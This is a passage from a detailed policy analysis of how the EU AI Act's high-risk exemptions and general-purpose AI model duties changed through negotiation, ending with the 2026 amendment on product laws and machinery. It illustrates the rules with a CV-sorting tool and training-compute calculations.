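Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act* reports that Parliament's legal office then criticised the exemptions, but leading members kept them in a revised text. Schmalenberger (2023), in *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’*, asked Parliament to release the office's opinion. Parliament replied that its Legal Service had not issued a formal opinion, but it published an informal "non-paper" from the service, dated 13 October, on Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III.

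On 24 October the negotiators agreed on the mechanism. The agreed wording, in the Council of the EU's note of 24 November, has four conditions instead of three.

| September draft | Agreed text | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task of low complexity | Narrow procedural task | Wider |
| Confirms or improves a minor factor in a human assessment | Improves the result of a human activity that is already complete | Unclear |
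| Preparatory task for an assessment | The same | None |
| No equivalent | Detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review | Wider |

The second condition is hard to compare with its earlier version because it no longer limits the system to minor factors but now requires a person to have finished the work first.

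Overall, the exemption moved toward what Parliament had reportedly wanted. The notes do not show who proposed each change, so some may have come from the Council.

### The final rule

The final Article 6(3) closely follows the October deal. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies if the system meets any one of the four conditions, although Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) gives the impression that it must meet all four. On a literal reading, a provider whose system meets one condition does not also have to prove that the risk is insignificant.

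*Recital 53*, available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains the conditions with examples. Narrow procedural tasks include sorting incoming documents into categories and finding duplicate applications. Polishing the language of a finished document counts as improving completed work, and translating documents before someone assesses them counts as preparation. The example for the condition on patterns is a tool that checks whether a teacher's marks depart from that teacher's usual grading.

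A provider whose system profiles people cannot rely on any of the four conditions. As in EU data protection law, profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their reliability or their performance at work.

Article 6(4) keeps the September safeguards. A provider that considers its system exempt must document its assessment before launch, register the system and hand over the documentation if an authority asks. The 2026 amendment changed the registration duty. The Commission can add or modify conditions for exemption only if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk, according to the copy of the law in *Article 6 classification rules for high-risk AI systems*. It must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection.

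### A CV-sorting tool under five texts

Suppose a company sells employers a tool for handling job applications. The basic version files each CV under the right vacancy and removes duplicates. The full version also predicts how well each applicant would do the job and lists the strongest candidates first.

| Text | Basic version | Full version | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | High-risk | High-risk | Legislators, through the list |
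| Council, 2022 | Not high-risk | High-risk | The provider, under Commission rules still to come |
| Parliament, 2023 | Probably not high-risk | Probably high-risk | The provider, but an authority has three months to object |
| Draft, September 2023 | Not high-risk | High-risk | The provider for the basic version, the profiling rule for the full one |
| Final law | Not high-risk | High-risk | As in the September draft |

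Under the final law, the full version of the tool is high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application, because predicting an applicant's performance is profiling. Parliament's text was less strict for this version because its Article 6 had no profiling rule. Under that text, the company could have argued that the recruiter's review made the risk insignificant, and the authority would have had to decide whether to object.

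Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, even a tool that removes duplicate CVs would have had to meet all the high-risk requirements, because it is meant for recruitment. Under the final law, its provider only has to document why the tool is exempt and register it.

A third version of the tool, which checks whether applicants for a nursing job have listed a valid licence, is harder to classify. The provider could call this a narrow procedural task, since it resembles looking something up in a register. But if the hospital automatically rejects every applicant the tool doesn't mark as licensed, a qualified nurse whose CV is misread loses the job, and the tool has clearly influenced the outcome. The provider first decides whether such a tool is exempt, and an authority may never review that decision.

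### Changes to the list

The negotiators also changed which uses are on the list. The Commission's proposal excluded credit-scoring systems that "small scale providers" put into service for their own use. The Council kept a version of this exemption for small companies and added the pricing of life and health insurance to the list, with the same exemption. The Presidency proposed dropping both exemptions in September 2023, and neither is in the final law, which is therefore stricter than the Commission's proposal on these uses. But Parliament secured an exception for AI that detects financial fraud.

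The Council removed three of the Commission's entries on policing and borders. Parliament also deleted one of them, on police tools for detecting deepfakes, but wanted to keep the other two, which covered police software that searches large data sets for hidden patterns about people and systems for checking whether travel documents are genuine. The final law classifies neither as high-risk. Parliament's additions included systems that watch for cheating in exams, systems meant to influence voters, and systems for forecasting migration. The final law includes the first two but not the third.

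Parliament also wanted to ban several biometric uses. In November 2023 the Presidency proposed accepting a few of these bans and treating the remaining uses as high-risk. The final deal did this, according to the Council of the EU's note of 26 January 2024. For example, the law bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for safety and medical reasons, and classifies it as high-risk elsewhere. This is weaker than the ban Parliament sought, but stricter than the Commission's proposal, which listed emotion detection as high-risk only when used by police or by migration and border authorities.

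### Which changes were dilution

The table shows how the three tests of dilution apply to the changes in Article 6 and to the small-company exemptions. The second test is whether a change requires less of providers that claim an exemption. It does not apply to comparisons with the Commission's text, which had no general exemption.

| Change | Covers fewer systems or providers? | Requires less of exempt providers? | Acts later or through a weaker instrument? |
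|---|---|---|---|
| Council's text compared with the Commission's | Yes | Not applicable | Partly, since the Commission would define the exemption later |
| Parliament's text compared with the Commission's | Yes | Not applicable | Partly, since it left details to guidelines |
| September draft compared with Parliament's text | Probably not | Mixed: no notice, but documentation and registration | Yes, the three-month review is gone |
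| Final law compared with the September draft | Yes | No | No |
| Final law compared with the Council's text | Mixed | No, it requires more | Mixed |
| Removal of the small-company exemptions | No, it covers more | Not applicable | No |

The final law clearly weakens the Commission's general rule, because some systems with listed uses are no longer high-risk. Whether it is also weaker than the Council's text is less clear. It can exempt systems that perform preparatory tasks, and because such tasks can matter a good deal to a decision, this includes some systems whose output is not "purely accessory", the Council's test. But the final law also has an absolute rule on profiling and duties to document and register, which the Council's text lacked. The Council wanted the Commission to set binding rules on the exemption, whereas the final law puts the conditions in the article itself and leaves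 the explanation to guidelines.

The final law drops the requirement in Parliament's text that providers notify an authority, which would have had three months to object. This makes the procedure weaker, but the substantive rules are probably stricter than Parliament's, because systems with a listed use are high-risk by default and those that profile people cannot be exempted.

### The case for and against self-assessment

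Critics object that the companies that would have to pay to meet the requirements also decide whether they apply. Morgan Lewis reported this concern among consumer and privacy activists two days after the October deal, and said it was still unclear how much proof a provider would need. Aida Ponce Del Castillo, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, warned in Social Europe's *The AI Act* that the conditions might let some high-risk applications escape the law.

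The wording gives these critics some support. The conditions depend on a system's intended purpose, which the provider describes. Penalties are also limited. Under the September draft, a provider faced a fine if it misclassified a system to avoid the requirements or failed to correct the problem when told to, and the final law keeps this approach. A provider that makes an honest mistake and corrects it in time can avoid a fine for the misclassification. Parliament's text would have fined providers that misclassified a system and launched it before the deadline for objections, whatever their motive.

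Supporters of an exemption reply that automatic classification would have covered harmless tools, which is the reason the Council gave for its change in 2022. The employers' federation BusinessEurope commended the Council's decisions on classification, though it still thought the law would hold back the use of AI in Europe. The CV tool that removes duplicates is a good example of a harmless tool, since requiring its provider to run a full risk-management process would cost money and protect almost no one.

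The Commission's proposal also included self-assessment. Providers would have decided whether their system matched an entry on the list, and for most listed uses they would have checked their own compliance without an outside body. The final law adds a step in which providers judge the system's risk. Under the profiling rule, they cannot make that judgement for many of the systems people worry about most, such as those that score borrowers or rank job applicants.

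Systems that shape a decision without profiling anyone are harder to classify. An AI tool that summarises case files for a judge might count as preparatory, but a summary that leaves out an important fact could change the judgment.

The argument about harmless tools supports an exemption, but it doesn't show that providers should be able to use it without notifying an authority. Parliament's one-page notice would also have freed the basic CV tool from the high-risk requirements. The practical problem was that authorities might have received thousands of notices, with only three months to object to each. The final law avoids that workload but relies on authorities to find the doubtful cases later.

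Guidance could make self-assessment more reliable by giving providers and authorities the same examples to work from. The law required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft that May (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The guidelines are also non-binding (Inside Privacy, *EU AI Act Update*). It is too early to know how often providers will misclassify their systems, because the requirements they would avoid by doing so do not apply until December 2027.

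## Duties for general-purpose AI models

The rules on high-risk AI systems are based on what a system is meant to do, so they suit a tool for sorting CVs but not a general-purpose AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT, which can draft letters, write code or rank job applicants. Legislators left such models out of the AI Act in 2021 but had given them their own chapter by 2023. Under the final law, every developer of a general-purpose model has some duties on transparency and copyright, but only developers of the most capable models must test them and reduce their risks.

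### The Council's drafts before ChatGPT

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no dedicated rules for general-purpose AI. In a recital, the Commission only asked suppliers, including suppliers of pre-trained models, to cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies that build AI systems. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis from a research group in Grenoble, the Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, such as those trained to classify images. It expected builders of high-risk systems to get the information they needed from their suppliers.

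The Slovenian Presidency made the exclusion explicit in November 2021. Its new Article 52a treated general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose, so selling or using one would not "trigger any of the requirements", according to the Council of the EU's cover note. The recital gave speech recognition, translation and question answering as examples, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). A company that marketed such a system for a regulated use would become its provider and take on all the duties. A small firm that turned someone else's language model into a hiring tool would therefore have been responsible for a model it had not built and perhaps could not inspect.

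France reversed this in May 2022. Its draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022), placed duties on the original developer if its system "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one. The developer would have to meet the requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, instructions and accuracy, but not those on automatic logs or human oversight. Where these requirements refer to a system's intended purpose, the developer would have to read that phrase as any possible high-risk use.

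The French draft also let developers avoid the duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in their instructions, provided they did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt, but open-source systems were not. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reports that the working party discussed the text on 17 May.

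The Czech Presidency kept the duties but put off the details. Under Article 4b of the Council's general approach, high-risk requirements would reach general-purpose systems only through an implementing act, a binding Commission measure on which a committee of national officials votes. The Commission would first have to consult and assess the impact. The Council of the EU's note of 25 November 2022 explains that this would let member states "keep the final say". The Grenoble analysis suggests that another motive was to avoid a clash between governments whose views were drifting apart. The change diluted the French draft by moving the content of the duties from the law into a later act.

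OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after Coreper had sent ministers the text of the general approach and six days before they adopted it. The rules on general-purpose systems had not changed since a Czech draft of late September, according to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*.

### Parliament's Article 28b

The European Parliament was still working on its position when ChatGPT appeared, so it had time to respond. Its amendments of 14 June 2023 added Article 28b on "foundation models". Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes the definition, which covers models "trained on broad data at scale" that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The duties in Parliament's text applied to the model itself, regardless of its later use, whereas those in the Council's text depended on whether a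 system might be put to a high-risk use.

Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law, and the environment. They would have had to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove. Developers of generative models would also have had to disclose that content was AI-generated, design their models not to produce illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

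The reasoning for these duties was that some problems are easier to fix in the model than in the products built on it. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) cites Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of Parliament, who described the aim as covering the whole chain from model to finished product. If a model handles some languages badly, for example, its developer can fix that once, early in development, instead of leaving every customer to deal with it separately.

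Lawyers disagreed about how demanding these duties were. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) points out that foundation models would not be high-risk by default and would therefore avoid the law's most onerous requirements. Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, written about the May 2023 version, calls the duties "extremely far-reaching". It predicts that models such as GPT-3 and PaLM 2 would probably have to leave the market if the law were already in force. This prediction leaves out the time developers would have had to prepare. But Article 28b did treat a start-up's model in much the same way as GPT-4, which gave negotiators a reason to look for a tiered system.

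### The October landing zones

The Spanish Presidency outlined duties for foundation model developers in the Council of the EU's note of 17 October 2023. Every developer would document its model and evaluate it with standardised tests before release. After release, the developer would give information to the companies building on the model and let them test it.

Developers of "very capable" models would have additional duties. They would regularly have outside experts, vetted by a new AI Office, attack the model to find its weaknesses (red-teaming), and would send the Office the results. They would also assess and reduce risks, including risks to society as a whole, and independent auditors would check their compliance with the transparency duties.

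The Presidency suggested identifying very capable models by the amount of computation used to train them. It gave no figure but proposed that the threshold match the best models expected in 2024 and 2025. The developer of a model above the threshold could argue that the model was not very capable, and the Office could in exceptional cases classify a model below it as very capable.

A separate rule would have covered general-purpose systems "at scale", meaning those with at least 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. Both numbers were in square brackets to mark them as provisional. The EU's Digital Services Act also uses 45 million users as its threshold for "very large" online platforms. Providers of at-scale systems would also have needed external red-teaming and risk assessment. A chatbot with 50 million European users could therefore have fallen under the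 stricter duties even if its model was small.

### The dispute in November

France, Germany and Italy objected to this plan in the Council's telecommunications working party on 9 or 10 November (accounts differ), opposing binding rules for foundation models. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reports that "several Member States", including France and Germany, were against the tiered approach. Negotiators from the Council and Parliament planned another technical meeting for 14 November.

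In a joint paper that month, France, Germany and Italy argued that the AI Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, because the risks come from its use. They also thought untested rules could hold back a young industry in which Europe was trying to compete. Instead of the two tiers, they proposed codes of conduct that developers would have to follow, with no penalties at first. Developers would also publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails.

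The argument for regulating only uses of AI has some force, because the original proposal did regulate uses and an unused model harms nobody. But companies that deploy a model often cannot see how its developer trained it, let alone correct a flaw in it. Regulating only uses would place the whole burden on these companies, many of which are smaller than the developer. Some dangerous uses, such as help with cyberattacks, are also not products that a provider would register as high-risk.

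The economic argument was partly about two start-ups building their own large models, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Both governments hoped these companies could compete with American developers.

On Sunday 19 November, the Commission circulated a possible compromise that kept the tiers but added codes of practice for models with systemic risk. The three governments wanted similar codes, but their paper proposed them as a replacement for legal duties, whereas the Commission's compromise kept duties in the law alongside the codes.

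The Presidency developed this into full articles, which it sent to Coreper on 28 November. The Council of the EU's note calls the obligations "very limited". Developers could show that they complied by following a code of practice approved by the Commission or by "alternative adequate means". The three governments still withheld their support, Agence Europe reported before the ambassadors met on 1 December.

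The last trilogue began on 6 December and ran overnight for about 22 hours. When negotiators broke off on 7 December, they had provisionally settled the rules on general-purpose models. They returned the next day to negotiate the other disputes, mainly over police use of AI. Gstrein and colleagues put the whole negotiation at 36 hours. Agence Europe reported 32 hours, but before the talks had ended.

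### Three versions in two months

The table compares the October plan, the November proposal and the final law. The final provisions come from the European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 53*, online copies of the law as it stood in July 2026, and from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

| | October landing zones | 28 November proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for the top tier | No figure | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
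| User threshold | 10,000 businesses or 45 million end users, for systems | 10,000 businesses, for models | 10,000 businesses, as one criterion when the Commission designates a model |
| Model evaluation | All developers | All developers | Top tier only |
| Adversarial testing | By vetted outside experts, for the top tier and widely used systems | Described in the documentation "where applicable" | Required for the top tier, but not by outsiders |
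| Role of codes | Voluntary code on reducing risks | A way to show compliance with all the duties | The same, until a European standard exists |
| Act that changes the computing threshold | Implementing act | Implementing act | Delegated act |

In the final law, the duty to evaluate a model with standardised and up-to-date methods applies only to models with systemic risk. The November text applied it to every model. However, Article 53 requires every developer to keep technical documentation that includes "the results of its evaluation", which would be hard to complete without evaluating the model.

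The adversarial testing requirement became weaker and then stronger again. The October plan required outside red-teaming. In November the Presidency asked developers only to describe any internal or external adversarial testing in their documentation. The final law requires developers of systemic-risk models to conduct and document adversarial testing, but they may use their own staff.

The November text also required developers to mark AI-generated output so that software could detect it. The final law puts this duty in its transparency chapter and applies it to providers of AI systems, so a company that only supplies a model to others does not have it.

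### How the computing threshold works

The threshold counts floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. For most large language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations used in training, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (the words or word fragments it learns from). The 6 is there because, for each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out how to correct the parameters.

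| Model | Calculation | Operations | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 400 billion parameters, 45 trillion tokens | 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4.5 × 10¹³) | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The final threshold, agreed in December, covers the second model, which November's version would have covered only if 10,000 businesses were using it. The first model would reach the final threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

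The Grenoble analysis describes another way to make the estimate, multiplying the computers' speed by how long they ran. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each averaging 400 trillion operations a second, would pass 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days and 10²⁶ in about 290.

The formula is less reliable for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. For these, N should be the number of parameters in use. If a model with 400 billion parameters used only 40 billion per token, training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold. The formula also covers only a single training run, while the law counts the "cumulative" amount of computation used for training.

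Negotiators considered thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ operations, according to the Grenoble analysis. The lowest would have covered a model with one billion parameters trained on 170 billion tokens, which is tiny by 2023 standards. A July 2023 research paper suggested the highest as an example of a level at which a model might have dangerous capabilities. According to the analysis, the idea of regulating by computation came from AI governance researchers and entered the negotiations late.

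The main argument for a threshold based on training computation is that a developer can estimate the number before training starts, and an authority can check it without settling what counts as a dangerous ability. The main objection is that computation is only a proxy for capability. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation, so a model below the threshold may come to match older ones above it. A fixed threshold can also become too broad, because the law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. As those improve, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations may fall far behind them.

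The law allows for some of this. A model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer can argue that it exceptionally does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. But the threshold had not changed by July 2026.

### The business-user threshold

In October, the threshold of 10,000 business users applied to AI systems, alongside a threshold of 45 million end users. In November, the business-user threshold applied to models instead, and reaching it was enough to put a model in the top tier, however little computation its developer had used. The Presidency dropped the end-user threshold.

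In the final law, it remains in Annex XIII, which lists what the Commission must consider when designating a model. According to the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. The number of registered end users is another criterion, but it has no set threshold. A popular model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations can therefore stay outside the top tier until the Commission designates it.

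This weakens the November proposal for widely used models of moderate size, but traces of the older approach remain. Recital 111, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, still gives a model's market reach as a reason to treat it as a systemic risk, although Article 51 no longer has a separate condition for reach. The European Commission also lists the number of users among its possible grounds for designating a model.

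### Implementing acts and delegated acts

The law leaves many details for the Commission to settle through implementing or delegated acts, and the institutions disagreed about who should control the Commission's decisions. National officials vote on a draft implementing act in committee, and Parliament cannot veto it. The Commission adopts a delegated act by itself, but Parliament or the Council can then block it. The Council therefore prefers implementing acts, and Parliament prefers delegated ones.

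The November note lists six powers they disagreed on. The Presidency wanted implementing acts for all of them but warned that it would probably have to concede some, and asked governments which ones were critical.

| Power | Result in the 2024 law |
|---|---|
| Changing the computing threshold | Delegated act |
| Updating the criteria for designating a model | Delegated act |
| Approving codes of practice | Implementing act |
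| Setting the procedure for fines on model developers | Implementing act |
| Setting rules for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision | Implementing act |
| Adapting the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems | Dropped |

The switch from implementing to delegated acts covered only the two powers that determine which models fall in the top tier. For those powers, Parliament gained an equal say with the Council. If the Commission wanted to raise the threshold to 10²⁶, national officials could not block the change in committee, but Parliament could veto it by a majority of its members.

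The final chapter contains neither the sixth power nor the duty it served. The November text still required general-purpose systems to meet adapted high-risk requirements if a customer could use them directly for a high-risk purpose, which was the core of the Council's Article 4b. Under the final text, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system. This is close to what Slovenia proposed in 2021, except that the company can now expect documentation from the model's developer.

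### Weaker duties, wider coverage

The final chapter is weaker in some places and stronger in others than the drafts that followed the Commission's proposal, as the two smaller models in the calculation above show.

Under Parliament's text, the developer of the model with 70 billion parameters would have had to reduce the model's risks and involve independent experts. Under the version discussed in November 2023, it would have had to evaluate the model and document the results. Under the final law, it has only the basic duties on transparency and copyright. If it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the parameters, it needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The French draft of 2022 had expressly included open-source systems, and in November 2023 the Presidency was still asking governments whether they could accept an open-source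 exemption.

By contrast, the developer of the model with 400 billion parameters would have had only the basic duties under the November version, unless the model had enough business users. Under the final law, the developer has all the top-tier duties, even if the model is open-source.

The final law imposes weaker duties on most models than Parliament's text did, though its coverage of the largest models is wider than in the November proposal. Dropping vetted outside testers diluted the October plan most clearly, because no other duty in the chapter requires a developer to let outsiders examine its model before release. The Commission can evaluate a model, but only after release. The final law also omits Parliament's duty to design generative models so that they do not produce illegal content.

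Parliament wanted developers of generative models to summarise the copyrighted data they used for training. The final law broadened this transparency duty, requiring every developer of a general-purpose model to summarise all the content it used for training.

### Explaining the outcome

Industry pressure is the most common explanation for the weaker duties. The Grenoble analysis calls the regulation of model developers one of the "most contentious and heavily lobbied topics" of the trilogues, and developers had frequent contact with governments. Within six weeks, the Presidency removed external red-teaming and audits, probably the most intrusive duties for a developer, from its text. But pressure from developers does not explain why the threshold then fell by a factor of ten. Industry's interests were also divided, because companies that build on other firms' models benefit when the developers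 have to document them.

National industrial policy fits the timing better. The plan included outside testers before France, Germany and Italy objected, but no longer did by 28 November. The three countries were also only one government short of being able to block the law in the Council. A blocking minority needs at least four member states with 35% of the EU's population, and the three already had nearly half. The Presidency therefore had good reason to make concessions before a fourth joined them. Still, the three did not get the law they had asked for, one without binding duties on models.

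These two explanations are hard to separate because a government defending its national start-up would ask for much the same changes as one giving in to the start-up's lobbying. The Council's notes record what the Presidency proposed but don't explain why governments wanted it.

ChatGPT's release probably explains why the rules moved from systems to the models behind them and why systemic risk became a separate category. Gstrein and colleagues describe Parliament's text of June 2023 as the first full draft to take account of these developments. The release cannot be the reason legislators took up general-purpose AI, because the Council had already been drafting rules on it for a year. It also does not explain why duties became weaker between October and December 2023, because public concern about powerful AI should have made the rules stricter.

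Both sides were also under time pressure, because Spain's Presidency ended on 31 December 2023 and the European elections were due in June 2024. A failed trilogue could have left the law to a new Parliament. This gave the negotiators a reason to agree on short duties and leave the details to codes of practice, which they did. Since the deadline affected both sides, it is not evidence of which side should have given way.

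The most plausible account combines these explanations. ChatGPT put the models on the agenda, the three governments' resistance reduced the duties, and the deadline made codes acceptable to both sides. These explanations do not account for the lower threshold. Parliament may have demanded it in return for lighter duties on smaller models, which would fit the rest of the deal. However, the Council's notes stop before the final trilogue and do not show who proposed 10²⁵.

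## The 2026 amendment of the AI Act

In the 2026 amendment, Parliament and the Council postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements, stopped applying them directly to AI in machinery, and banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. Six days before the final trilogue, the Presidency gave the ambassadors four options, A to D, on the main dispute. Negotiators adopted option D and most of option C.

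### Two lists of product laws

The dispute was about Annex I of the AI Act, which lists EU product laws in two sections. Section A originally contained twelve laws, including those on machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. Providers of high-risk AI in these products must meet the AI Act's requirements directly, alongside those of the product law. Section B covers aircraft, cars and other transport. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to these products, and its technical requirements apply only through the rules for each sector.

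If an AI sensor that stops lift doors from closing on people is high-risk, the company that makes it has to run the AI Act's risk-management process and make sure the system keeps logs. If the law on lifts moved to Section B, the company would have neither duty under the AI Act and would have to wait to see what the Commission added to the rules on lifts.

Parliament wanted to delete Section A and move all its laws to Section B. The Presidency warned in the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (17 April 2026) that this would largely exempt the sectors those laws cover from the high-risk rules "in the foreseeable future". It also expected the law to fragment, with different rules and supervisors for each sector.

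Both institutions were internally divided. According to press reports collected in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, the centre-right in Parliament pushed for sectoral rules with Germany's backing, while the centre-left and several member states opposed them. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz called EU rules a "corset" on industrial AI. But the day before the April trilogue, his coalition partners in the German parliament, the Social Democrats, urged their European colleagues to resist the change, warning of gaps in protection and an advantage for foreign companies.

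### From the first mandate to the failed trilogue

The mandate that Coreper agreed on 13 March was more cautious than the Commission's proposal. Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act* said it "puts the brakes on the Commission's ambitions". On product laws, the Council mainly offered guidance. The Council of the EU's *Explanatory note on the third compromise text* (2026), written a week earlier, shows that the Presidency had added a duty for the Commission to explain how companies can comply with the AI Act and product laws at the least cost.

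The first trilogue took place on 26 March, and by mid-April staff had settled most of the technical points. Five topics remained for the politicians: Annex I, the new ban, the powers of the AI Office, the deadline for marking AI-generated content, and the deadline for regulatory sandboxes.

On Annex I, the Presidency proposed a five-part compromise on 17 April and asked the ambassadors how much further they would go. It listed moving machinery to Section B as one possibility. On 22 April Coreper was still almost unanimously against moving any of the laws, but it let the Presidency offer more to prevent duplication. The Presidency then added joint standards and a limit on which product risks count to its standard offer. Both had been optional extras on 17 April.

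It was not enough, and the trilogue of 28 April ended without a deal. In its note of 30 April, *Preparation for the trilogue* (Council of the EU, 2026), the Presidency recalled "a brief moment" when Parliament seemed about to accept. This is one side's account, and the Presidency had a reason to suggest that a deal was close, because it was about to ask ambassadors for further concessions.

### The offer and the four options

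The enlarged package had six parts, and most of them are in the final law.

| Presidency's offer, 30 April | Adopted law |
|---|---|
| The Commission can switch off an AI Act requirement where a product law protects people equally well | Included, with a wider scope |
| Commission guidelines on combining procedures, due by 1 August 2027 | Included |
| Providers need not identify risks that their system's intended purpose "manifestly" does not pose | Dropped |
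| Manufacturers keep their choice of how to have a product checked | Included |
| The Commission requests standards that cover the AI Act and product laws together | Included |
| A narrower definition of "safety component", with related rules in Article 6 | Included, with changes |

Option A was this package alone. The other options went further:

- Option B gave the Commission until 2 August 2027 to decide which requirements to switch off, and added quality management to the articles it could consider.
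- Option C kept that deadline and extended the list to all of Articles 17 to 25, which cover the duties of providers, importers, distributors and suppliers.
- Option D moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B.

Negotiators met again on 6 May and announced a deal on 7 May. Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, reported that the deal loosens and postpones duties for industry and adds a new ban. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release.

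The new Article 2(13), in the final text published by the Council of the EU, has the scope of option C. Requirements in "Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 may be limited" only if the product law gives equal or better protection and the limit does not reduce "the overall level of protection". The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the details, as in options B and C. But it must do so by delegated act, whereas every version in the April note used implementing acts. Parliament can therefore veto the Commission's choices, which it could not have done under the Council's offer.

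The law also contains option D. It moves machinery from Section A of Annex I ("Section A, point 1 is deleted") to Section B, where the Machinery Regulation is now point 21. The Council therefore conceded one of the twelve laws, and Parliament dropped its demand for the other eleven.

The April note described option D in one line with no conditions, but the final law attaches several. The Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" that add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The rule is looser for aviation, which was always in Section B, because the Commission only has to take the technical requirements into account when it writes new rules.

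The list for machinery leaves out Article 26, which sets the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI systems. A factory that uses an AI-controlled press will therefore not have those duties under the AI Act, even if the Commission copies every listed requirement in full.

The transfer may also explain why negotiators dropped the proposed limit on risk management. The Presidency's main example for the limit was machinery, where a provider might otherwise have to consider fundamental rights that a machine barely affects. That example no longer applied once machinery had left Section A. Article 9 stayed as it was, so the final law is stricter on risk management than the Council's offer.

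### What counts as a safety component

An AI system inside a regulated product is usually high-risk only if it is a "safety component". The 2024 law defined this as a part that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The Presidency told ambassadors that a revised definition would "clearly reduce the number of AI systems" in the high-risk category.

The adopted definition keeps both tests but narrows the first. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to protect people's health and safety, or property. Article 6 adds that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of things such as convenience, performance or quality control is not a safety component. Under the article's next paragraph, however, such a system still counts as one if its failure would endanger health and safety.

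AI that decides which lift goes to which floor to shorten waiting times is not a safety component, because its purpose is convenience. If the same software also controlled the brakes, a failure could injure passengers, and the software would count as a safety component whatever the manufacturer called it. Because of this second test, which looks at the consequences of failure, the new definition may exclude fewer systems than the Presidency suggested. It mostly helps companies whose systems were previously doubtful cases.

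Another new paragraph has a clearer effect. AI is no longer high-risk under Article 6(1) if the product it is used in needs an outside check only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. Parliament asked for much the same limit in 2023, but negotiators dropped it. The April draft would have kept products in the high-risk category if they needed the check for cybersecurity reasons. The final law omits cybersecurity, so fewer products count as high-risk than under the Council's offer.

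### Later dates and older systems

The high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose use the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed these as the latest possible dates, and the Council made them fixed. Fixed dates make planning easier but prevent the requirements from applying earlier.

The delay will have effects long after 2027 because Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements begin to apply, until their design changes significantly. According to a recital in the amendment, a single unit sold before the deadline exempts all later units of the same type and model. A company that sells its first copy of a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 can still sell it unchanged in 2031, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 has to meet every requirement. The postponement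 gives companies 16 more months to launch exempt systems. Frequent updates may end the exemption for some of them, depending on what counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

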